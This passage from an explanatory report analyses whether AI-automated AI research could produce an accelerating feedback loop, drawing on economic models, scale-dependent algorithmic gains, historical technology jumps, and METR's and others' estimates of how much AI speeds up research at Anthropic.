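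How much this slows the loop also depends on where past improvements came from. Cunningham and colleagues quote the AI researcher Beren Millidge's view that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". Filtering the text used in the first stage of training looks like a one-time gain. Data for later stages, such as problems with checkable answers, may be easier to keep producing, and AI could help write and verify these problems. Ho and Whitfill would consider an intelligence explosion less likely if most software gains turned out to come from better data, but they don't rule it out, because AI could help produce that data.

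### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

Suppose AI did half of all research tasks instantly and at no cost, and the tasks had to be done in fixed proportions. The human researchers would move to the other half, and research would go twice as fast. Making AI better at the tasks it already did would not speed up research any further. If AI did 90% of the tasks, the limit would be a tenfold speedup. Economists call this a Baumol effect, in which the activities that don't improve come to dominate the total cost.

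Tadepalli's baseline assumes researchers can partly make up for a shortage of one kind of work with more of another, which raises the limits to about 6-fold and 370-fold. Either way, the loop can continue only if the share of tasks that need people keeps shrinking. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, likewise treats AI's effect on a research field as depending on how many tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

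No public record shows how fast that share is shrinking, so Tadepalli infers it from METR's time horizon. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than the horizon and none longer. Given the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60% of the work left to people. Counting only the horizon growth that comes from software, he gets a capability return of 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. This is the counterpart of *r* for the range of tasks AI can do, and it too must exceed 1.

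The central estimate is high, but the method assumes that only a task's length makes it hard. People might still need to choose research directions long after AI can handle month-long programming jobs, and the calculation doesn't account for this.

Tadepalli combined the two returns in 200,000 simulations that varied all the inputs. In 49% of them, both returns exceeded 1. He warns against reading this figure as the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. The efficiency return was the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Better data on how quickly leading models become cheaper to run would therefore help more than better data on any other input.

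### Training runs and the limits of parallel research

Some steps take time however many researchers are available, and long training runs are probably the most important. Chan and colleagues note that there is little direct evidence on how much such steps would slow progress. They suggest that developers could keep improving an existing model after its main training. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* responds that more efficient algorithms can shorten training runs and experiments. But a company that doubles its training efficiency has to choose between training an equally capable model in half the time and training a better one in the same time.

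Ord expects each feedback loop to have some minimum generation time. If a full round of improvement always took at least a month and raised algorithmic efficiency by half, efficiency could grow by at most a factor of 130 a year. That would be extremely fast, but no longer accelerating. Ord describes a plausible sequence in which progress speeds up as AI replaces people, settles at a much higher steady rate once the loop can't get any shorter, and finally levels off as improvements run out. Such an explosion could still produce years of progress in months.

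Adding researchers can't remove all the waiting. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them, test them and then start again with what they had learned. In the Jones equation, by contrast, a large enough workforce can produce any amount of progress in any length of time, however short.

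Trammell adds "parallelization technology", meaning whatever helps researchers divide up work, avoid duplication and combine results, such as software that coordinates a team of AI agents. If this technology improves at least as fast as the effective workforce grows, the usual condition on *r* still holds. If it improves more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology being developed, progress still explodes, but later. If it improves only fast enough to support steady growth, automation may speed up research without making it accelerate indefinitely.

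In Trammell's model, an *r* below 1 would still rule out an explosion on fixed inputs, but an *r* above 1 would no longer be enough to predict one. AIs doing research may be much easier to coordinate than people, since copies can share code and experiment logs immediately. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain, after which coordination could again become a limit as the workforce grows. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time, to see when extra agents stop helping.

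### The 15% threshold and the 9% estimate

Cunningham and colleagues avoid modelling each brake by asking how much research productivity rises when AI becomes slightly more capable. Their test for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three quantities:

return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points gained from better algorithms

The loop sustains itself if the product of the three terms exceeds 1. The estimate uses an all-input figure of 1 for the return to research, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. It uses 6.5 ECI points per unit of growth in the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency for the last term, so a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The middle term must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional ECI point must make research at least 15% more productive. Over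 4.5 points, gains of that size compound to roughly a doubling, so research effort doubles each time algorithmic efficiency does.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the gain starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. Spreading this fourfold gain over the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 gives about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency would raise research effort by a little under half.

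The 9% is probably too high as an average for the period. People tend to overestimate how much AI speeds them up, and faster staff do not make experiments run faster. If labour has a weight of one-third in research, a fourfold gain in labour productivity raises research effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3% per point. The survey was also about Claude Mythos Preview, whereas the ECI score is for an Opus model. But an average over more than a year is a poor guide to the latest models, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. Their calculation dates from September 2026, before METR's November assessment of how much AI has accelerated progress at Anthropic.

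The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate. It is inversely proportional to the return to research, so using Ho and Whitfill's figure of 1.89 for language models would lower it from 15% to about 8%, just below the 9% estimate. If algorithmic efficiency grew only 1.5-fold a year while inputs tripled, the threshold would be about 42%. The calibration is more useful for identifying what companies should measure than for judging whether the loop already sustains itself.

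### Growth spurts

Development might not keep accelerating after the threshold is passed, because AI is likely to help with some parts of model development much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

The feedback loop weakens if AI can improve only some of the necessary steps in training. If two steps each used half the compute and AI made one of them ten times as efficient, total compute would fall from 100 units to 55, making the whole process 1.8 times as efficient. Another tenfold gain in the same step would reduce the total only to 50.5 units. At the start, a 1% improvement in that step would raise overall efficiency by about 0.5%. After the first tenfold gain, it would add only 0.09%, so the loop would have lost more than four-fifths of its strength even if AI were as good at improving the step as before.

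Progress can speed up again if AI becomes able to improve the other step. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest early gains where checking a result takes few resources, such as in making finished models run faster. Testing a new model architecture takes many more, so architecture research could become the step that limits overall progress.

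## How large insights are and how unevenly they arrive

Progress can also be uneven because insights differ in size. If most of the gain in algorithmic efficiency comes from many small improvements, good and bad months average out and a forecaster can extrapolate a trend. But the date of a milestone is harder to predict if most of the gain comes from a few large insights, because it depends on when they are found.

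Suppose a milestone needs an 81-fold rise in algorithmic efficiency while compute stays fixed. Researchers might find about 40 insights a year, each worth 2.8%, or one ninefold insight every two years on average. If insights arrive at random, efficiency triples in an average year and the average wait is four years in both cases. With small insights, there is an 80% chance that the wait will be between 3.6 and 4.4 years, but with large ones that range widens to between 1.1 and 7.8 years. One more small insight brings the expected date forward by about nine days, while one large insight cuts the expected wait from four years to two.

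### Taking the transformer apart

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Anson Ho and co-authors, 2024) estimated from published results that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.8 times a year. The most direct evidence on the size of past insights comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), an attempt to identify which changes produced that gain.

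One study began with ablation experiments, which remove or replace one part of a system to measure how much it contributes. The researchers trained a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters (adjustable numbers), swapped one modern component for an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. No swap doubled the compute needed. Moving the step that rescales the network's internal values back to its older position took 87% more compute. An older way of representing word order took 44% more, and older schedules for adjusting the model during training took less than 5% more. Papers that introduced an improvement generally reported larger gains than later papers that compared it with alternatives.

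The gains also overlapped. Reverting four components at once should have required 3.4 times as much compute if the separate gains multiplied, but it required only 1.3 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run far worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. A forecaster who multiplies the published gains of many small insights will therefore probably overestimate the total.

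Together, all the components the researchers tested, including the transformer design, explained less than a tenfold gain on small models. Other published innovations added less than another tenfold. Most of the 22,000-fold gain remained unexplained, so the researchers looked at whether some changes matter more in larger models.

One study compared transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, the older design that transformers replaced) at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 26 times as much to reach a better loss of 4.4. But a transformer with four older components trailed the modern one by a similar factor at every size.

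The other change that matters more at scale is how developers balance model size and training data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan recommended using ten times as much compute to train a model about 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much data. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that both should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this correction made little difference at the sizes Kaplan's team had tested but nearly a tenfold difference for the largest models.

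They then extrapolated to 2 × 10^23 operations, which they take as the 2025 frontier, and got a total gain of 21,400-fold over the LSTM. The switch to transformers accounted for a factor of 846, the Chinchilla correction for nearly 10, and everything else combined for only about 2.5. Because these gains multiply, it is natural to compare them by their logarithms, and on that measure transformers and the Chinchilla correction account for 91% of the total.

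The extrapolation reaches about two million times more compute than Gundlach and colleagues used for any LSTM. In their sensitivity analysis, the central estimate of the total gain from 2012 to 2023 is 3,360-fold, but changing the difference between the two designs' scaling exponents by 25% can move it as low as 485-fold or as high as 35,860-fold. The two large insights account for most of the gain throughout that range. Better settings for large LSTMs might also narrow the gap between the designs, since few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs.

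### An insight without a fixed size

The fitted curves make it possible to work out what the same insight is worth at different scales. Suppose a company that knows only LSTMs discovers the modern transformer, and treat the whole design as one insight. With *C* for training compute in operations, and 1.9 for the loss that no model can get below, the fits are:

transformer loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

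LSTM loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Setting the two losses equal gives the compute an LSTM would need to match the transformer. Dividing that by the transformer's own compute gives the compute multiplier, *m*:

m ≈ 0.0000094 × C^0.388

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.4. The last column of the table converts the multiplier into time saved, using the earlier formula and assuming that effective compute grows tenfold a year.

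| Transformer's training compute | Compute multiplier | Months saved |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 operations | 6 | 10 |
| 10^18 operations | 91 | 24 |
| 10^21 operations | 1,300 | 37 |
| 10^23 operations | 7,900 | 47 |

If the company tested the transformer only at 10^15 operations, it would conclude that the discovery was worth ten months, but at 10^23 operations it would be worth nearly four years. The size of such an insight depends on the training run, so a forecaster needs to know how its multiplier changes with compute and how large the run will be when a company uses the insight.

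Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives other examples. Gundlach and colleagues credit mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, with a twofold gain at any scale. One other study estimates a 7-fold gain at 10^22 operations and another estimates a 20-fold gain at 10^20, and in both the gain increases with compute. Filtering the training data may help less as compute increases. One study found that filtering helps when compute is scarce but that not filtering at all is best when there is enough compute.

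A scale-dependent insight can also look like a steady stream of new ones. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that trains the same kind of modern transformer every year with increasing compute. Its algorithmic efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against a plain transformer. Forethought reports that the transformer's advantage was already about 91-fold at the training compute of the original 2017 model. The advantage would then have grown roughly another 90-fold by 10^23 operations. On a logarithmic scale, about half the gain came with the discovery and half came from later, larger training runs.

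Scale-dependence also weakens the basis for the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues calculated it from measurements of how much capability improves with extra compute, and assumed that better algorithms improve it just as much. They acknowledge that the two effects can differ if algorithmic progress depends on scale.

Larger training runs may also affect when researchers find an insight. Forethought argues that even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale, so nobody could overlook the design for long. An insight worth a factor of 3 today might be worth a factor of 100 if researchers found it later and used it with more compute. If compute stopped growing, past gains at a fixed scale, which have been slower, would be a better guide than the frontier trend. But Forethought adds that very large models might make new kinds of insight possible, in which case past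 rates would be a poor guide.

### Estimates of yearly progress

The main estimate of Gundlach and colleagues is a 6,930-fold gain at the frontier between 2012 and 2023, or 2.23 times a year, somewhat below the 2.5 that Cunningham and colleagues attribute to them. At a fixed 10^18 operations, the gain is 155-fold, or 1.58 times a year. The frontier gain is about a third of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and co-authors estimated. Better data or many small innovations could explain the difference.

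The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, offers a check on the small-scale figure. Since 2024, participants have tried to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight chips. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* combines the speedrun's records with earlier results and finds that efficiency rose by a factor of 1.61 a year from 2019 to 2026. In a companion contest for a somewhat larger model, most records beat the previous one by a modest factor. No method in the speedrun clearly gave a much larger gain at large scale. So when scale is fixed, recent progress looks like a series of small steps.

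The close match between 1.58 and 1.61 is partly luck. For 2019 to 2023, the period both methods cover, the experiments predict a 2.85-fold total gain, while the speedrun figures imply a 6.77-fold gain. The competition also uses fixed data, and Gundlach estimates that better data, and better use of it, would raise the yearly gain to about 2.2.

Estimates are higher when they cover all of training and judge models by benchmark scores. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed that efficiency grew about 4 times a year, as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models at the frontier of algorithmic quality and estimates about 9 times a year, with a range of 3 to 40. The estimate of 9 is plausible if later stages of training have improved as fast as the first. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence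 Explosion* (2025), Anthropic informally estimates that those stages add a further threefold gain each year, which would combine with a threefold gain from the first stage to give 9.

Ho (2026), in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives a best guess of 10 times a year for all training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, gives an even higher figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. That estimate comes from tracking the least compute any model has used to reach each of several capability levels, then averaging the rates of decline using subjective weights.

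| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Small models, fixed data | 1.6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | First stage of training, at the frontier | 2.2 |
| Ho and co-authors, 2024 | First stage of training | 2.8 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Benchmark capability, best algorithms | 9 (3–40) |
| Ho | All training | 10 (2–50) |
| MIRI | Matching capability levels already reached | 60 |

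All of these numbers are uncertain. Ho's 2024 analysis assumed that every company had equally good algorithms at any given time. Parker Whitfill pointed out that companies with more compute may also have better algorithms, and Ho accepts that the true growth rate could therefore be as low as one-ninth of the estimate.

The source of such large gains is also puzzling. A rate of 10 times a year implies a millionfold gain in efficiency over the almost six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, yet the two designs are fairly similar. Ho attributes the difference partly to scale-dependent insights and partly to better data, including text generated by other models. DistilBERT, an early example of a model that learned from another, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. Ho also notes that capabilities improved in the year before he wrote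 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale-dependent insights.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on lumpy progress

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, argued about the size of AI insights well before these measurements existed. They call progress lumpy if it comes in a few large advances. The question matters to Hanson because a team that made one large advance might get far ahead of its rivals. He expects change to be rapid once AI can replace most workers, but spread across the world.

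In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, Hanson starts from research on innovation in general, which finds that most of the value usually comes from many small innovations. He allows for exceptions, such as nuclear weapons and the origin of humans, but sees no sign so far that AI is one of them.

Yudkowsky's counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go without studying human games. In a passage Hanson quotes, Yudkowsky stresses that it discarded everything people knew about Go, still played better, and improved very quickly. Because it did this without redesigning itself, he thinks a sudden leap doesn't require AI that improves AI.

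Hanson replied that one large advance is weak evidence about how often large advances occur, just as one big earthquake shouldn't much change anyone's view of earthquakes in general. Two large advances in a row would be stronger evidence. He also proposed a test. In most research fields, the distribution of citations among papers follows the same curve once each paper's count is divided by the field's average. If progress in machine learning were unusually lumpy, a few papers should receive an unusually large share of the field's citations. Hanson predicted that they would not.

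Hanson himself pointed out a weakness in the test. Citations might depend on a paper's rank within its field, in which case the curve would look the same no matter how large the top advances were. One commenter raised a different objection, citing the first atomic bomb, where many small improvements each added nothing to the explosive yield but together took it from zero to 22 kilotons.

Yudkowsky's broader argument also involves a threshold. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes his comparison of humans with chimpanzees, which share about 95% of our DNA but have far less general intelligence. He thinks this "lightly suggests" that a mind may become much more powerful "once the last gear is added". The evidence does seem weak, since it is a single case and evolution works very differently from AI research.

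In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, most insights were worth little at a fixed small scale, which fits Hanson's view. Yudkowsky's view fits better when compute is growing, because one design then accounts for most of the gain. But a large insight does not have to give one company a lasting lead. After Google published the transformer, its rivals built their models on it.

### Sudden jumps in other technologies

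*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), from the research group AI Impacts, looks for sudden jumps in 38 trends in the history of technology, including the height of buildings, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the power of explosives. For each new record, the researchers extended the earlier trend as a straight line or an exponential curve and calculated how many years of progress at the old rate the record represented. They counted a jump as robust if it was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend, which was partly a matter of judgement.

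They found ten events that each produced a robust jump equal to more than 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Five more produced robust jumps of 10 to 100 years, and another 48 produced jumps of at least ten years, but the earlier trend in those cases was unclear. Nuclear weapons are the most extreme example. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half the power of TNT to twice its power, weight for weight. One of the first atomic bombs was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by the same measure.

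Large robust jumps occurred in 32% of the trends. An average trend had one only about once per thousand years, but these jumps accounted for 14% of all progress. These figures probably overstate how common jumps are, because the researchers chose many of the trends after people suggested they might contain one.

Some jumps came from steady progress that crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they could not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until they had enough range, in 1919. By then they were about four times faster than the best liners. Grace thinks someone following rockets in the 1950s could have predicted that the first intercontinental missiles would bring a similar jump.

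Trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, also had more jumps, with an average of 4.6 per trend against 0.7 for other measures. Atomic bombs, for instance, weren't clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same destructive effect. A forecast tied to one AI benchmark may therefore be more exposed to sudden jumps than one tied to the overall value of AI's work.

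Neither of the two AI trends in the study had a substantial jump. Progress in computer chess was so smooth that a result four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out. AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that made deep learning famous, was only a few years ahead of a short trend in image recognition. Two trends are too few to show that AI progress is unusually smooth, and the study predates today's language models.

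Large jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace counted these quickly and suggests checking the count. If the count holds up, a forecaster who sees a sudden jump in AI should also consider whether progress will be faster afterward.

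The size of a jump also depends on the trend used for comparison. The *Great Eastern*, an 1858 steamship, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which puts it roughly 400 years ahead of a steady trend. But growth in ship sizes had been accelerating, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that accounts for this.

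## Measuring how much AI already speeds up AI research

Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research at Anthropic range from less than 2 times to about 12 times. Much of the disagreement disappears once it is clear what each figure measures. Four quantities are easily confused:

- Code output is the amount of code that staff produce in a given time.
- Labour uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies the work researchers get done in a given time. It covers everything they do, including reading, planning experiments and interpreting results.
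- The rate of algorithmic progress is how fast algorithmic efficiency, *A*, grows. It depends on compute for experiments as well as on labour.
- The pace of progress is how fast AI capability rises, as a multiple of an earlier rate. It depends on training compute as well as on *A*.

Code output, researcher productivity, algorithmic progress and overall AI progress are different measures, and a gain in one usually produces a smaller gain in the next. A researcher who produces eight times as much code but spends half the week on other work is not eight times as productive. If researchers get three times as much done but have no more chips for experiments, new methods won't arrive three times as fast. And if algorithmic progress speeds up while training compute grows at its usual rate, overall progress speeds up by less. Under the assumptions discussed below, an eightfold rise in code output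 could make overall progress only 1.3 times as fast.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on the overall pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The equivalent of two to three full-time METR employees worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) explains that the team saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models.

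METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the team held this view, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The part of the case that METR could publish relies on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied other choices, such as the assumed distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa notes that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

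Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

METR also guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably played a large role when progress first sped up in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The people closest to the work disagree about AI's share. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip experiments that took a day or two to implement and now try far more ideas, while another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI still mostly helps people do research, and can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own.

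Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and METR states that it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" because the details could help other developers go faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The estimates of algorithmic progress would be especially useful here, because without them outsiders have to infer from benchmark scores how much faster insights are arriving.

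A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), examines what Anthropic told the public in August. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, if AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic said in its public report that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. According to Brinsa, a private version that METR read was less definite. It gave a central estimate for the speedup factor of just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they might already have crossed the threshold.

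These measurements are too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, but it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models.

The result surprised some well-informed people. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward largely because of METR's report.

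### From twice the pace to ten times the labour

If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates the speedup for researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

The first step goes from the pace of progress to algorithmic progress. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better algorithms have to supply all the extra growth in effective compute. Let *s* be the share of ordinary progress that comes from algorithms, measured on a logarithmic scale. To multiply the overall pace by *g*, algorithmic progress must speed up by a factor of

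f = 1 + (g − 1)/s

Doubling the overall pace of progress requires algorithmic progress to go three times as fast if algorithms normally supply half of progress, or 2.5 times as fast if they supply two-thirds. These figures match Cotra's estimate of 2.5 to 3, which she then widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Next, Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, and that they combine in the simplest standard way (economists call this a Cobb–Douglas function). With experiment compute on its old path, a labour uplift of *L* speeds up algorithmic progress by the square root of *L*. Turning this round gives

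L = f²

so making algorithmic progress 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times the labour.

The first row of the table assumes that the pace doubles, that algorithms supply half of ordinary progress, and that labour has half the weight in research. Each later row changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Algorithmic progress | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 3.0× | 9× |
| Algorithms supply two-thirds of progress | 2.5× | 6× |
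| Algorithms supply 42% of progress | 3.4× | 11× |
| Labour has a weight of 0.55 | 3.0× | 7× |
| Labour has a weight of one-third | 3.0× | 27× |
| AI multiplies the pace by 1.3 | 1.6× | 2.6× |
| AI multiplies the pace by 1.7 | 2.4× | 6× |
| AI multiplies the pace by 3 | 5.0× | 25× |

The 42% comes from the growth rates given earlier, about 4.5-fold a year for training compute and threefold for *A*. The 0.55 weight is Greenblatt's, as reported by METR researcher Kwa (2026). The one-third is Ho and Whitfill's estimate of labour's share of OpenAI's research budget. Lifland and colleagues use a pace of 1.7 because METR attributes only about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

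The answer depends most on how much overall progress has sped up and how much weight labour has. If the speedup rises from 1.3 to 3, the two ends of METR's range, the uplift needed rises from under 3 to 25 with nothing else changed.

The square rule also assumes that extra labour can partly make up for scarce compute. If the elasticity of substitution between the two were 0.5, unlimited labour could at most double the pace of algorithmic progress. So if AI has doubled the pace by adding labour, that is evidence against the most severe compute bottlenecks.

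### When the easier ideas run out

Doubling the pace would initially take an uplift of 4 to 9 times. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, while the human staff keeps growing at about its old rate, so AI has to supply more and more uplift to sustain the new pace. Cotra suggests that after several months at that pace, the necessary uplift may be about 10 times, though it could be substantially more or less.

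The Jones equation gives a rough check. Suppose *A* normally triples each year and the return to research is 1 when labour and compute are counted together. After six months at twice the usual rate of algorithmic progress, *A* is about 1.7 times what it would otherwise have been. Keeping up the doubled rate then takes 1.7 times as much research effort. Since labour has half the weight, labour has to triple, so an initial uplift of 4 has to grow to 12.

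If the initial uplift is 9, the same calculation gives 81. Nobody at Anthropic has reported anything close to that. Either AI's contribution is smaller or more recent than this case assumes, or the difficulty of finding new ideas is rising more slowly. The estimate of 10 is therefore much less certain than the argument that labour uplift must exceed the gain in the overall pace.

A tenfold uplift is also worth more than having ten times as many researchers, because they would get in each other's way. Cotra compares it to a researcher experiencing ten days for every day that passes in the outside world. She doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring more people, no matter how many.

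### What researchers say about their own speed

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said that AI speeds them up by about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's estimate. They voted with emoji reactions on how much the most capable internal model sped up their own work in October. Brinsa reports that METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

The reported figures have risen quickly. In an earlier survey of heavy users at Anthropic, the median was 2 and the mean was over 3, according to wunan, a LessWrong user who suspected that the true effect was smaller. The spring 2026 survey gave 4. Even if people always exaggerate, a rise from 2 to 12 would show that something had changed, provided they exaggerate by about the same factor each time. We can't safely assume that, because the surveys asked different people in different ways. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk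 report and found that the report's survey of model use provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the sample size, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them.

A 2025 trial gave METR a particular reason for doubt. METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to list tasks from their own projects, 246 in all, and randomly decided which ones they could use AI for. With the tools of early 2025, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers still believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

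If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same proportion in the spring survey, their reported fourfold uplift would actually be a little under threefold. This is only an illustration, because the models are now far better and the staff have much more practice with them. The trial is too old to show what AI can do for a programmer now, but it is still a good reason not to trust people's impressions of their own speed.

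A later round of the experiment found a speedup instead of a slowdown. Returning developers were about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits were about 4% faster. But METR (2026) considers these results very weak evidence about how much the speedup has grown. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, so the people who gained most from it were the least likely to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. It still thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than in early 2025.

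### What eight times as much code is worth

Code output is a convenient measure because a company can count it. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa tried to work out what this means for labour uplift.

The simplest version assumes that researchers used to spend a share β of their time on coding (a different β from the one in the Jones equation) and that AI doesn't help with the rest. If code output rises by a factor of *M*, labour uplift is

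U = M^β

With *M* at 8 and β at 0.5, the uplift is about 2.8. Kwa keeps β fixed but is unsure of its value. The uplift would be 1.9 if β were 0.3 and 4.3 if it were 0.7.

The uplift depends surprisingly little on whether code can replace other research work. If the two are poor substitutes, researchers who code faster would spend less time coding and more on the work that now limits their progress. To produce eight times as much code in less time, they would have to code 23 times as fast if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. If code is a good substitute for other work, they would spend nearly all their time coding, and a speedup of about 4 would be enough. The uplift is between 2.75 and 3.07 in both cases. Code and other work can't be useful only in fixed proportions, because code output could then at most double, and it rose eightfold.

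The formula assumes that the new code is as good as the old. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for tasks on which they could use AI. If the same were true at Anthropic, the real increase in code would be about 4.4-fold. Kwa's estimate falls to between 1.8 and 2.1 after also allowing for AI helping less with high-stakes code. Researchers may also write tools they wouldn't have built by hand, such as a diagram of every task in a project. These tools add many lines but little progress. On the other hand, speeding up the other half of their work by 30% would raise the simple estimate from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa's final estimate is about 2.5 from coding agents alone, though some colleagues at METR disagree with the analysis.

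Cotra's conversion can also be used to estimate the overall pace of progress from labour uplift. The table gives labour half the weight in research and algorithms half the weight in progress. It does not account for easier ideas being used up, so the last column is, if anything, too high.

| Estimate of labour uplift | Uplift | Algorithmic progress | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa, second quarter of 2026 | 2.5× | 1.6× | 1.3× |
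| Anthropic staff survey, spring 2026 | 4× | 2.0× | 1.5× |
| Anthropic staff polls, October 2026 | 12× | 3.5× | 2.2× |

The first two rows fit Anthropic's statement in April that AI-driven acceleration was "well short" of a sustained doubling. Only the staff polls support a doubling by October. By Kwa's method, researchers with eight times the code output would also have to do everything else about 12 times as fast to reach an uplift of 10.

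### Choosing experiments

AI could also speed up research by helping a company get more from each experiment. In April, Anthropic said the acceleration was mostly in engineering rather than research judgement, so this effect was probably small then.

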